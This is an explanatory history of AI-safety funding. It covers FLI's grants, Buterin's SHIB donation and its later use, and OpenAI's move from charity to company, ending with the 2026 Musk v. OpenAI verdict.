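The small awards funded very little researcher time. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected hers to pay for one part-time researcher for a year, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

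Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It had followed the competition from the start to see whether good proposals would go unfunded, decided that they would, and added $1,186,000. The extra money also eased Musk's requirement that FLI spend his $6 million evenly over three years. If FLI funded projects that lasted only one or two years, it could have too few projects left to use the third year's money. Open Philanthropy could fund short projects without that difficulty, and it persuaded a number of applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

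Open Philanthropy, the second funder, provided about a sixth of the money and had a noticeable effect on who received it. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of its advisers and joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff thought those four would probably have failed without him.

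About eight of the 37 projects had fallen below the funding cutoff before Open Philanthropy offered money. Six of the eight were going fairly well by their first annual reports. Open Philanthropy did not take credit for all of them, because FLI might still have funded some by cutting other grants.

By 2017 FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These totals don't measure whether AI became safer. Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition, thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising, though he had little confidence in these judgements. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some academics were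 relabelling their existing research plans as safety research.

Low budgets may have made this worse. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the money was not worth the paperwork. Open Philanthropy thought this might help explain why few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning, the method behind the neural networks that had been winning contests since 2012. The gap was serious because today's most capable AI systems are built on deep learning.

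Such grants are hard to judge by their size. Christiano, for example, later led early work at OpenAI on training AI systems from human feedback, which became a standard method. His $50,000 grant may have helped, but he was already working on these questions.

### A university centre and a free-standing charity

FLI made 37 awards within sixteen months of its founding, while CSER took almost three years to bring in its first postdoctoral researchers. Much of the difference was luck, because Musk happened to attend FLI's conference. But FLI also needed approval from fewer people. Its directors could call a meeting, write a letter and open a competition on their own authority, and one of them, Tallinn, paid for the conference.

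FLI's independence from any university also suits it to campaigning. In July 2015 it published a second open letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and it later took up lobbying. Universities seldom take sides as institutions because their academics disagree. CSER's staff can advise politicians, and they helped create a parliamentary group on future generations, but Cambridge would be unlikely to campaign in its own name for a pause in AI development.

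FLI moved quickly, but with weaker checks. A charity's board has legal duties, but no faculty or appointments committee reviews its choice of projects. Open Philanthropy called the all-volunteer model somewhat risky and complained that FLI had overstated the strength of the first batch of proposals. FLI had a reason to do so, because it was asking Open Philanthropy for money while helping it decide how much to give. Even so, Open Philanthropy was pleased with the results and later recommended $100,000 for FLI's general costs, again with reservations.

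### Who chose the subject

Critics object that a few rich people decided which dangers universities would study. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in Wired in 2022 that billionaires' money was drawing AI research towards speculative catastrophes and away from the harm existing systems do. *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of CSER, argued that the dominant approach to existential risk rested on moral views that most people do not share. Cremer added that senior colleagues had privately worried that criticising leading effective altruists would cost them funding.

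The overlaps between CSER and FLI support part of this complaint. Tallinn co-founded both, Wage gave to both, and Musk advised CSER and funded FLI's grants. When Cambridge told the national assessors that CSER had influenced FLI, its evidence was a testimonial from FLI's president. That testimonial is weak evidence of outside approval because the two organizations share a co-founder.

The donors' defenders reply that nobody else would have paid. Open Philanthropy regarded the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) competition as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Francesca Rossi, then president of the main international AI conference organisation, said in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it filled a gap in international funding. She had just won one of the grants, but the European Research Council's refusal also supports the defenders'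 argument. It does so less strongly than it first appears, because the bid was taken seriously enough to reach the final round and rank highly, and a second attempt might have won.

Public money followed the private gifts. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell pressed for wording similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. In 2023, the day after Cambridge opened the institute that now houses CSER, the British government announced £10 million for work on extreme risks, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*.

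The Russell episode supports both sides, because it suggests that private donors took a risk that a public agency later accepted, and that their choice influenced where taxpayers' money went. The defence is strongest for the gifts of 2012 to 2015, when CSER had tried and failed to get public money. It is weaker for later gifts, because donors had less reason to assume that public funders would refuse.

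The university's independence seems to have protected at least one critic. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* still lists Kemp as a CSER researcher.

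## Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute

FLI spent about $469,000 in 2020. In 2021 it received $670.5 million in contributions, more than 1,400 times as much, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects the charity's tax returns. Nearly all of it came from Vitalik Buterin, in a joke cryptocurrency that he had neither bought nor asked for. For years afterward, FLI did not need to raise money. It later spent some of the gift on political campaigning, which Buterin publicly rejected in 2026.

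### The tokens

Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency with no particular use that people trade for fun or in the hope that its price will rise. Its anonymous founder, known as Ryoshi, created one quadrillion tokens and sent half of them to Buterin. Anyone can send tokens to a known address on a public blockchain, so Buterin could not refuse them. U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Unveils What He Did With 500 Trillion SHIB* reports that he thinks the makers of several dog-themed coins sent him half their supply so they could advertise that he owned it.

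In the spring of 2021 the price of dog coins shot up, and those in Buterin's account were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. He expected the bubble to burst quickly. He sold what he could for ether and gave the proceeds away, including 13,292 ether to GiveWell, then worth more than $50 million, and 1,050 to MIRI. He also gave 50 trillion SHIB tokens to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis, and roughly as many to FLI. He destroyed most of the rest, about 410 trillion, by sending them to an address that nobody can use.

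FLI therefore got money that no other AI safety group was likely to receive. If Buterin had not given FLI the tokens, he might well have destroyed them too.

### From book value to cash

FLI valued the gift at $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites Politico. A US charity records a donated asset at its market value on receipt, which for tokens is the current price times the number received. But that price is only what someone just paid for a small quantity. When CryptoRelief received its share, Kris Marszalek, head of the exchange Crypto.com, told Fortune (2021) that the market could not absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the fund should sell slowly.

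Much of SHIB's early trading took place on Uniswap, an exchange whose users trade with a shared pool of two currencies instead of with each other. The software sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds *T* tokens and *D* dollars, someone who sells *n* tokens receives *D* × *n* / (*T* + *n*) dollars, ignoring fees.

Suppose the pool contains 1 million tokens and $1 million, so the price is $1, and a charity owns 9 million tokens. Its holding is worth $9 million on paper. If it sells everything at once, the pool ends up with 10 million tokens and $100,000. The charity gets $900,000, and the price falls to one cent. The charity could not have got more than $1 million however many tokens it sold, because the pool held only $1 million.

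The charity raises much more if it sells in small batches and, after each one, waits for new buyers to bring the pool back to its starting point.

| How the charity sells 9 million tokens | Proceeds | Share of paper value |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | $0.9 million | 10% |
| 9 batches of 1 million | $4.5 million | 50% |
| 90 batches of 100,000 | $8.2 million | 91% |

Waiting to sell is risky because buyers may lose interest. Buterin assumed that they would and expected the sale of the SHIB tokens to raise $10 million to $25 million at most, but it raised about $500 million. The craze lasted longer than he expected, and large exchanges such as Coinbase listed SHIB that year, which brought in many more buyers.

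Press accounts disagree about whether FLI alone raised the $500 million. MEXC (2026) says FLI and CryptoRelief raised it together, while CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* attributes it to FLI. The tax return supports CryptoPotato. In 2021 FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets. If nearly all of that loss came from the tokens, they sold for about $542 million, or 81% of their book value. FLI ended the year with net assets of $537.1 million, up from $2.4 million a year earlier, which would have been impossible if it had shared $500 million with CryptoRelief.

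### Where the money went

FLI began by spending on research. In July 2021 it announced a multi-year, $25 million grants programme on existential risk. It also created fellowships in Buterin's name, which gave doctoral students tuition and a stipend of about $40,000 a year, and postdoctoral researchers about $80,000 a year. But most of the money left FLI in 2022, and very little of that went to the fellowships.

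| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

The fall in 2022 came from investment losses and grants, according to the accounts that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) filed with the German parliament's lobbying register. FLI had invested the proceeds from selling the tokens, and it lost $150.8 million when markets fell, more than it had lost in the sale itself. It also made $372.7 million in grants.

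Much of that grant money went to new organisations run by FLI's directors. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile based on tax returns, lists $162.6 million for the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' returns, in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 2* and on Cause IQ, show that they were made in 2022. Kindora names no recipient for most of the other $185 million that FLI granted that year.

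The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the group that runs the forum LessWrong. Its first return names four directors: Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn. All four also sat on FLI's board, and the return lists only one of them as independent. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, the president and treasurer, are married. Largely the same people therefore still decided how to use the money after it changed owners.

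Lightcone now pays for most of what FLI does. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million from Lightcone, more than 99% of FLI's contributions, so FLI's own net assets of $4.3 million are a poor guide to how much it can spend. In 2024, individual and new donors gave only $85,000, according to an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, while FLI spent about $17 million.

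FLI describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment that gives it long-term stability. A typical endowment pays out around 4% or 5% of its value each year. Lightcone's payment to FLI in 2025 equalled 31% of the $147.7 million Lightcone held at the end of 2022. Unless its investments have done extremely well or another related organisation is adding to its funds, Lightcone is spending the capital. That is reasonable for people who expect the most important decisions about AI within a few years, but it makes the stability temporary.

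The arrangement also affects whether FLI can lobby. A US charity that gets nearly all its money from one source would normally count as a private foundation, which in effect cannot lobby. FLI's accounts instead classify it as a supporting organisation, which counts as a public charity because of its ties to another public charity, regardless of how many donors it has. Supporting organisations can lobby within limits.

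Some of the money is harder to follow. In 2022 Lightcone put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and Kindora lists a later payment of $8.5 million to the same foundation. Lightcone says it closely advises on how the fund distributes the money. But outsiders cannot easily connect the resulting grants to FLI, because the community foundation makes them under its own name, alongside grants from its many other donors.

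Since the gift, FLI's grants to other groups have ranged well beyond AI. They include $619,861 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risk, and $1.1 million for a project to conserve biodiversity. The Improve the News Foundation received three grants worth $8.3 million in total to help people judge the news. Those grants fit FLI's interest in how people find out what is true, but they deserve more scrutiny than the others because Tegmark, FLI's president, founded the recipient.

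FLI's grants totaled $26.7 million in 2025. Its list of 2025 grants, published in July 2026, has eight entries worth $7.08 million, about a quarter of that total. FLI has also paused its PhD fellowship, which was its most direct way of bringing new people into technical safety research.

### The Nya Dagbladet grant

FLI had to learn quickly how to give away large sums with hardly any paid staff. It spent less than $200,000 on salaries in 2021. In 2022 it received scores of grant applications from around the world, including one from a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper.

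In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered this foundation $100,000. Tegmark had signed a letter of intent to make the grant. His brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the newspaper.

FLI says it learned of the newspaper's positions only through background checks in the months after the offer, and then withdrew the offer. It paid the foundation nothing. Tegmark posted FLI's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum and answered questions there. He wrote that his brother had published some articles in Nya Dagbladet but had never worked there or received money from it. He also said FLI had been slow to respond because he had been at his mother's memorial service.

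The checks stopped the payment but came too late to prevent the offer. FLI says it withdrew the offer before Expo made it public. Someone who read Swedish could have found out the newspaper's politics in an afternoon. Tegmark is Swedish and had a relative who wrote for the paper, so he was better placed than most American grantmakers to see the problem.

The affair suggests that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, could issue a letter of intent in the charity's name before anyone had done basic research on the applicant, though it doesn't show that FLI sympathised with the far right. Requiring a second person to approve such letters would have been a simple safeguard, and a more useful one if that person did not depend on Tegmark.

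### Buterin's objections in 2026

On 13 March 2026 Buterin wrote a long post on X about FLI. Other users had been linking him to its policy campaigns because of his gift, and he wanted to make clear that he did not endorse the campaigns.

Buterin said that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had won him over in 2021 with a roadmap covering the main existential risks, from biology, nuclear weapons and AI, along with "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives" (epistemics here means how people work out what is true). He said FLI had since turned to cultural and political action. By his account, FLI argued that artificial general intelligence had become a much more urgent problem since 2021 and that somebody had to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets.

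FLI's spending partly supports his description. Its marketing and communications spending rose from $1.9 million in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, to $5.8 million in 2025. Legal and professional costs rose from $2.0 million to $4.4 million over the same period. But the grants for nuclear research and for better judgement of news fund the sort of work he says he was promised. FLI seems to have added a large political programme to the roadmap without abandoning the rest.

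Buterin objects mainly to the method, because he thinks that spending large sums on coordinated political campaigns easily produces policies that are both authoritarian and fragile, even if the campaigners intend neither. One example is a rule that AI models or machines for making DNA must refuse dangerous requests. He considers such safeguards easy to get around, and he fears that once people do, governments will go further by banning open-source systems or favouring one approved company. He wrote that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

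That sequence is plausible for open models. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a government that relies on refusals has a reason to restrict downloads. The objection is weaker against other kinds of regulation. For instance, a requirement to let outsiders test a model before release doesn't depend on the model refusing anything or require the government to choose a winner.

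Buterin prefers to fund technology that helps people protect themselves. He has recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and other systems for privacy and cybersecurity. Better security would help against criminals who use AI and against AI systems that break into computers. It would do much less to stop a company from training a system it cannot control, which is one reason FLI's supporters think rules are necessary. The disagreement depends partly on which danger one considers greatest and partly on whether one trusts governments to use new powers well.

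Buterin approves of some of FLI's current work. He praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI features on its home page among its recent projects.

### What a donor can require afterwards

Buterin has very little legal power over how FLI uses the money. FLI calls his gift "unconditional", and in its accounts it defines unrestricted money as money that its managers and board can use as they choose within the charity's main objectives. FLI's stated purpose is to support research and initiatives that safeguard life, which is broad enough to include political advocacy.

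A roadmap that a charity shows to a donor normally explains its plans, and it becomes binding only if both sides make it a condition of the gift. Without such a condition, Buterin would probably need to show that FLI had deliberately deceived him to recover the money. A change of strategy several years later is poor evidence of that, and disliking a campaign does not entitle him to a refund. He could complain to the attorney general of Pennsylvania, where FLI is registered, if FLI spent the money outside its charitable purposes or to enrich its directors.

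According to the current edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Finances*, the gift helps to guarantee its independence, and Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI also refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. A charity that had to ask its largest donor before changing course would have found it harder to respond to the large changes in AI between 2021 and 2026.

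The weakness is that nobody else can easily hold the board to account either. FLI has no members who elect its directors, it needs little money from small donors, and its main funder shares most of its board. In 2025, FLI also paid one director $470,826 in salary and another $333,185 in consulting fees. The payments are legal and FLI disclosed them, but they are another reason to want directors with no financial stake in the organisation.

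Like Elon Musk in 2015, Buterin could have set terms at the start, such as forbidding the use of the money for lobbying or paying it in instalments. But he thought the tokens might soon be worth almost nothing, so a few weeks of negotiation could have cost more than the conditions were worth. He also believed he was giving at most $25 million. A simple rule for anything above that amount, such as holding it for purposes he and FLI agreed on later, would have covered most of what FLI eventually received.

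FLI appears to have attached conditions that Buterin had not when it passed the money on to Lightcone. Lightcone's first tax return classifies all of its $147.7 million in net assets as subject to donor restrictions.

Buterin can hardly put pressure on FLI by withholding another gift while it is still spending the reserve his first one created. He can still disagree publicly and fund other projects, and he has done both.

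## OpenAI's path from charitable pledges to a company

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity funded by donations. In the spring of 2026, investors valued the company that grew out of it at $852 billion. The charity's donors were not entitled to any share of the company for their gifts. Vitalik Buterin could object to the Future of Life Institute's campaigns but did not sue to stop them. Elon Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, sued to hold it to the purpose he said he had funded. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him.

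### The billion-dollar announcement

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk a plan for an AI laboratory in June 2015. The email is among the trial exhibits catalogued by The Verge (2026). The plan made safety "a first-class requirement" and would give ownership of the technology to a foundation. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz as the foundation's governors. Altman and Musk became OpenAI's co-chairs, and OpenAI received money from Moskovitz in 2017.

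OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015), named six people and three organisations as donors. Together they had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

Musk proposed the $1 billion figure that OpenAI announced. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. Musk replied that they needed a much bigger figure to avoid sounding hopeless, and promised to cover whatever the others didn't provide. By March 2024 the charity had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was close to Altman and Brockman's original goal and about a seventh of the announced amount.

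| Donor | Part in OpenAI's funding | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Founding donor and co-chair | $38 million in the trial evidence |
| Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna) | Grant in 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| Reid Hoffman | Founding donor who later gave more | No separate figure |
| Peter Thiel, Altman, Brockman and Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator | Founding donors | No separate figure |
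| Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research | Founding donors | No separate figure |
| Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb, Gabe Newell and others | New donors in 2018 | No separate figure |

Musk and Good Ventures therefore supplied about half of the money. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* puts Musk's total at $44 million. Musk had claimed $100 million, and OpenAI's lawyers questioned him at the trial about that claim and the $1 billion pledge, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

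### What Musk's pledge gave him

An organisation that expects a large gift starts to depend on it before the money arrives. Researchers who left secure jobs at Google needed to believe that OpenAI would still exist in five years, and a pledge of a billion dollars was reassuring even before the donors paid it. OpenAI then hired people and took on offices that it could not pay for without further gifts. Donors who have paid only a small part of a large pledge can withhold the rest if they dislike how the charity uses the money, while those who have paid in full can only complain. American courts sometimes enforce a pledge that a charity has relied on, but few charities want to sue a donor they hope will keep giving.

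Musk used this power in 2017. OpenAI's founders had estimated how much computing AGI might require and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise in donations. They and Musk began to plan a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Altman later told the jury that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, he suggested passing it to his children (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

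During these talks Musk stopped his gifts, which he says had been $5 million a quarter. AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations* quotes an email from Musk's financial adviser, Jared Birchall. Birchall wrote that the money would stay on hold until Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, "came to terms on the right path moving forward". Altman testified that this left OpenAI with very little cash. Hoffman then paid salaries and running costs.

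Despite the pressure, Musk's co-founders refused to give one person absolute control, and they also rejected his next idea, merging OpenAI into Tesla. He left the board in February 2018, after telling them that their chance of success was zero. OpenAI announced at the time that he would continue to donate. His quarterly gifts had already ended in 2017, but he kept paying rent for its main office, possibly until 2020.

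OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. Its major donors included Hoffman's foundation, Good Ventures and Sam Bankman-Fried's Alameda Research. In December 2018, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He was right about the cost, and OpenAI turned to investors for the money.

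### Open Philanthropy pays for a board seat

In March 2017, a few months before Musk's pause, Open Philanthropy recommended its $30 million grant from Good Ventures. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the main benefit would come from this role, more than from the work the grant funded.

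Open Philanthropy justified the role by arguing that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence over what happened than any group that only studied the risks. It looked for organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build such AI, were advancing the research and employed top people, and found two, OpenAI and DeepMind. A funder with a place inside one of them could encourage safety research, help make it a respectable career and learn early how the field was changing. It could also react to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead, which a grant for one line of research would not allow.

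Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He meant to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for serious analysis of future policy problems. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought laboratories might have to keep some breakthroughs secure.

The write-up also disclosed close ties between the two organisations. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be one of the two leading candidates, and at least two of them worked for OpenAI, which would receive the money. They may well have been right about OpenAI, but the disclosure only warned readers about the conflict.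 An assessment by people with no ties to either organisation would have done more to reduce it. From August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped including such disclosures in its public write-ups.

Defenders of the grant say that Karnofsky kept raising safety and governance with OpenAI's leaders. That is plausible, but directors owe their organisation confidentiality, and neither side has published an example of a decision that he clearly changed. The write-up's test for renewal was whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was "tangibly helping" to make OpenAI a positive force for safety, which outsiders still can't judge.

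Critics say the $30 million grant did harm by speeding OpenAI up, since it helped the lab run more experiments and reach the results that attracted much larger investors. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have existed anyway, and that without the grant it would have gone to investors sooner or its other donors would have given more. This answer was stronger in March 2017 than it looks in hindsight. Musk stopped his quarterly gifts within months, and in 2018 OpenAI missed its fundraising target by half, so $10 million a year was then a large part of its income. The grant probably gave OpenAI more room to work. It may also have let the charity put off selling shares, and it's hard to say which effect mattered more.

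Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then he and Daniela Amodei had married, and she and Dario had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.

### A charity in charge of a company

American law allows a charity to own a business as long as the charity's assets serve its purpose. In March 2019 OpenAI's directors created a company, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to staff, and put the charity's board in charge of it. They limited each investor's return, with the first investors able to get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the limits would go to the charity. Only a minority of the directors could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

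Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and about $10 billion more in 2023. The charity stayed tiny. In 2024, investors valued the company at $157 billion, according to Fortune (2024), while the charity reported total assets of $14.7 million in the tax return summarised in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The charity mattered because it could choose the board and had a claim on profits above the limits, though OpenAI was still losing billions of dollars a year.

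On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

The charity's control had formally worked as its designers intended, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

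The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but investors and staff could leave them with a company that had neither money nor people. Musk's pause in donations in 2017 had posed a similar threat, but the charity was able to find another donor then, whereas no donor was going to replace Microsoft's computers. The directors also made employees more likely to leave by explaining so little, since employees had no evidence to weigh against their trust in Altman and the value of their shares.

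By 2024 investors wanted to remove the limits on their profits. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI at first also planned to end the charity's control of the company, but decided in May 2025 to keep the charity in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. OpenAI's board refused, but the offer made it harder to undervalue the charity's share.

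OpenAI completed the change that October. The company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold in fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

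Whether the charity made a good bargain depends on how much profit OpenAI eventually distributes. Suppose the old limits had entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion. If the company distributed $500 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the old arrangement, but with 26% of the shares it now gets $130 billion. If the company distributed $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the limits and now gets $2.6 trillion, before dilution and any extra shares. The limits existed for extraordinary outcomes like the second, in which the charity now loses most of what it would have received.

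### What the money bought

OpenAI's donors received no shares, because a charity has none to give. They got a tax deduction, and several got seats on the board. At the top federal income tax rate in 2016 and 2017, a donor who could use the full deduction would have saved about $15 million in tax on gifts of $38 million.

The investors bought a claim on profits, which was capped at first but no longer is. Altman testified that they had put in about $175 billion, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. That is around 1,300 times what the donors gave. Hoffman donated to the charity, and in 2019 his charitable foundation was among the first investors in the company. The foundation can profit from that investment but not from his donations.

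Founders and staff also received shares for their work. Brockman told the court that his shares were worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why Brockman had not given most of that to the Foundation (Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). Altman testified that he was the only member of the executive team with no OpenAI equity.

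### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. By the trial, two main claims remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. One was breach of charitable trust. A recipient who accepts money for a specific charitable purpose holds it as a trustee and may not use it for anything else. The other was unjust enrichment, the allegation that the defendants had gained at Musk's expense in a way the law should reverse. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. During the case, OpenAI demanded that several nonprofits critical of it reveal their funders.

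Musk asked for as much as $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he gave. He also asked for the removal of Altman and Brockman and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. His side compared him to an early investor in a startup, which fits poorly with a case that depended on his having made a charitable gift.

A court first had to accept that Musk could sue. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that this was the threshold question, and donors often lose on it. OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had not legally made the cash donations because they had reached the charity through an intermediary. The same argument could defeat a lawsuit by anyone who gives through a donor-advised fund. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless let the claims go to trial, which most such cases do not reach.

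Musk's hardest problem was the lack of written terms for his gifts. OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness, including Birchall, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis and his former chief of staff Sam Teller, to name a specific restriction on the gifts, and none did, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Musk relied on conversations and on OpenAI's founding documents. The 2015 certificate of incorporation declared that OpenAI was not organised for anyone's private gain. Musk testified that he gave more than $10 million after his co-founders assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to The Verge's *After I received these reassurances* (2026).

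OpenAI denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever, and it had evidence that Musk had not expected it to. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* includes notes from a September 2017 call that record Musk saying they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation that was still "essentially philanthropic", and that they must not "lose moral high ground". The notes support OpenAI's position on its legal form, but they also give Musk some support on its purpose, since a for-profit company can still be philanthropic.

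Brockman's private journal was more damaging to OpenAI. In 2017 he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In another entry he worried that if the founders professed their commitment to the nonprofit and OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later, it would have been a lie. That suggests he knew what Musk believed at the time, but it doesn't show that anyone had agreed to binding terms.

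In his closing argument, Molo answered the objection that the Foundation was now one of the richest charities in the world. He said that someone who robs a bank of $1 million can't defend himself by pointing out that he left $100 million behind (Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). He also noted that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial. OpenAI portrayed Musk as a competitor who had founded xAI in 2023 and had wanted a for-profit OpenAI as long as he could run it.

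The trial began on 27 April 2026, and on 18 May the nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict after about two hours. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Swift and Miller (2026) report in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jury found Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims.

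Musk had argued that he had not understood what was happening until 2023, the year of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. The jurors had good reason to doubt this, because OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019 and Musk had complained on Twitter in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

Still, the time limit on suing leaves donors in a difficult position. In 2019 the limits on profit were in place and the charity was in charge, so Musk would have struggled to show that anything had gone wrong. By 2023 he had far more to complain about, but in the jury's view he was already too late. A donor who cares about a charity's legal form would do better to write it into the terms of the gift, with a right to sue or to get the money back. Musk could easily have demanded that in 2015, when OpenAI needed his name and money more than anyone else's.

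The verdict left other questions open, including whether a donor's understanding of a mission can bind a charity without a written condition. The jurors also didn't reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted in bad faith by trying to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. By then, the attorneys general had negotiated more from OpenAI than Musk won in court, since the Foundation kept control of the company. They did not need to prove a promise to a particular donor.

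Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities". Gonzalez Rogers warned that the appeal might be hard to win (Miami Herald). When Musk learned of OpenAI's conduct is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported on a separate Ninth Circuit appeal, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

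## Anthropic and the safety donors who led its first round

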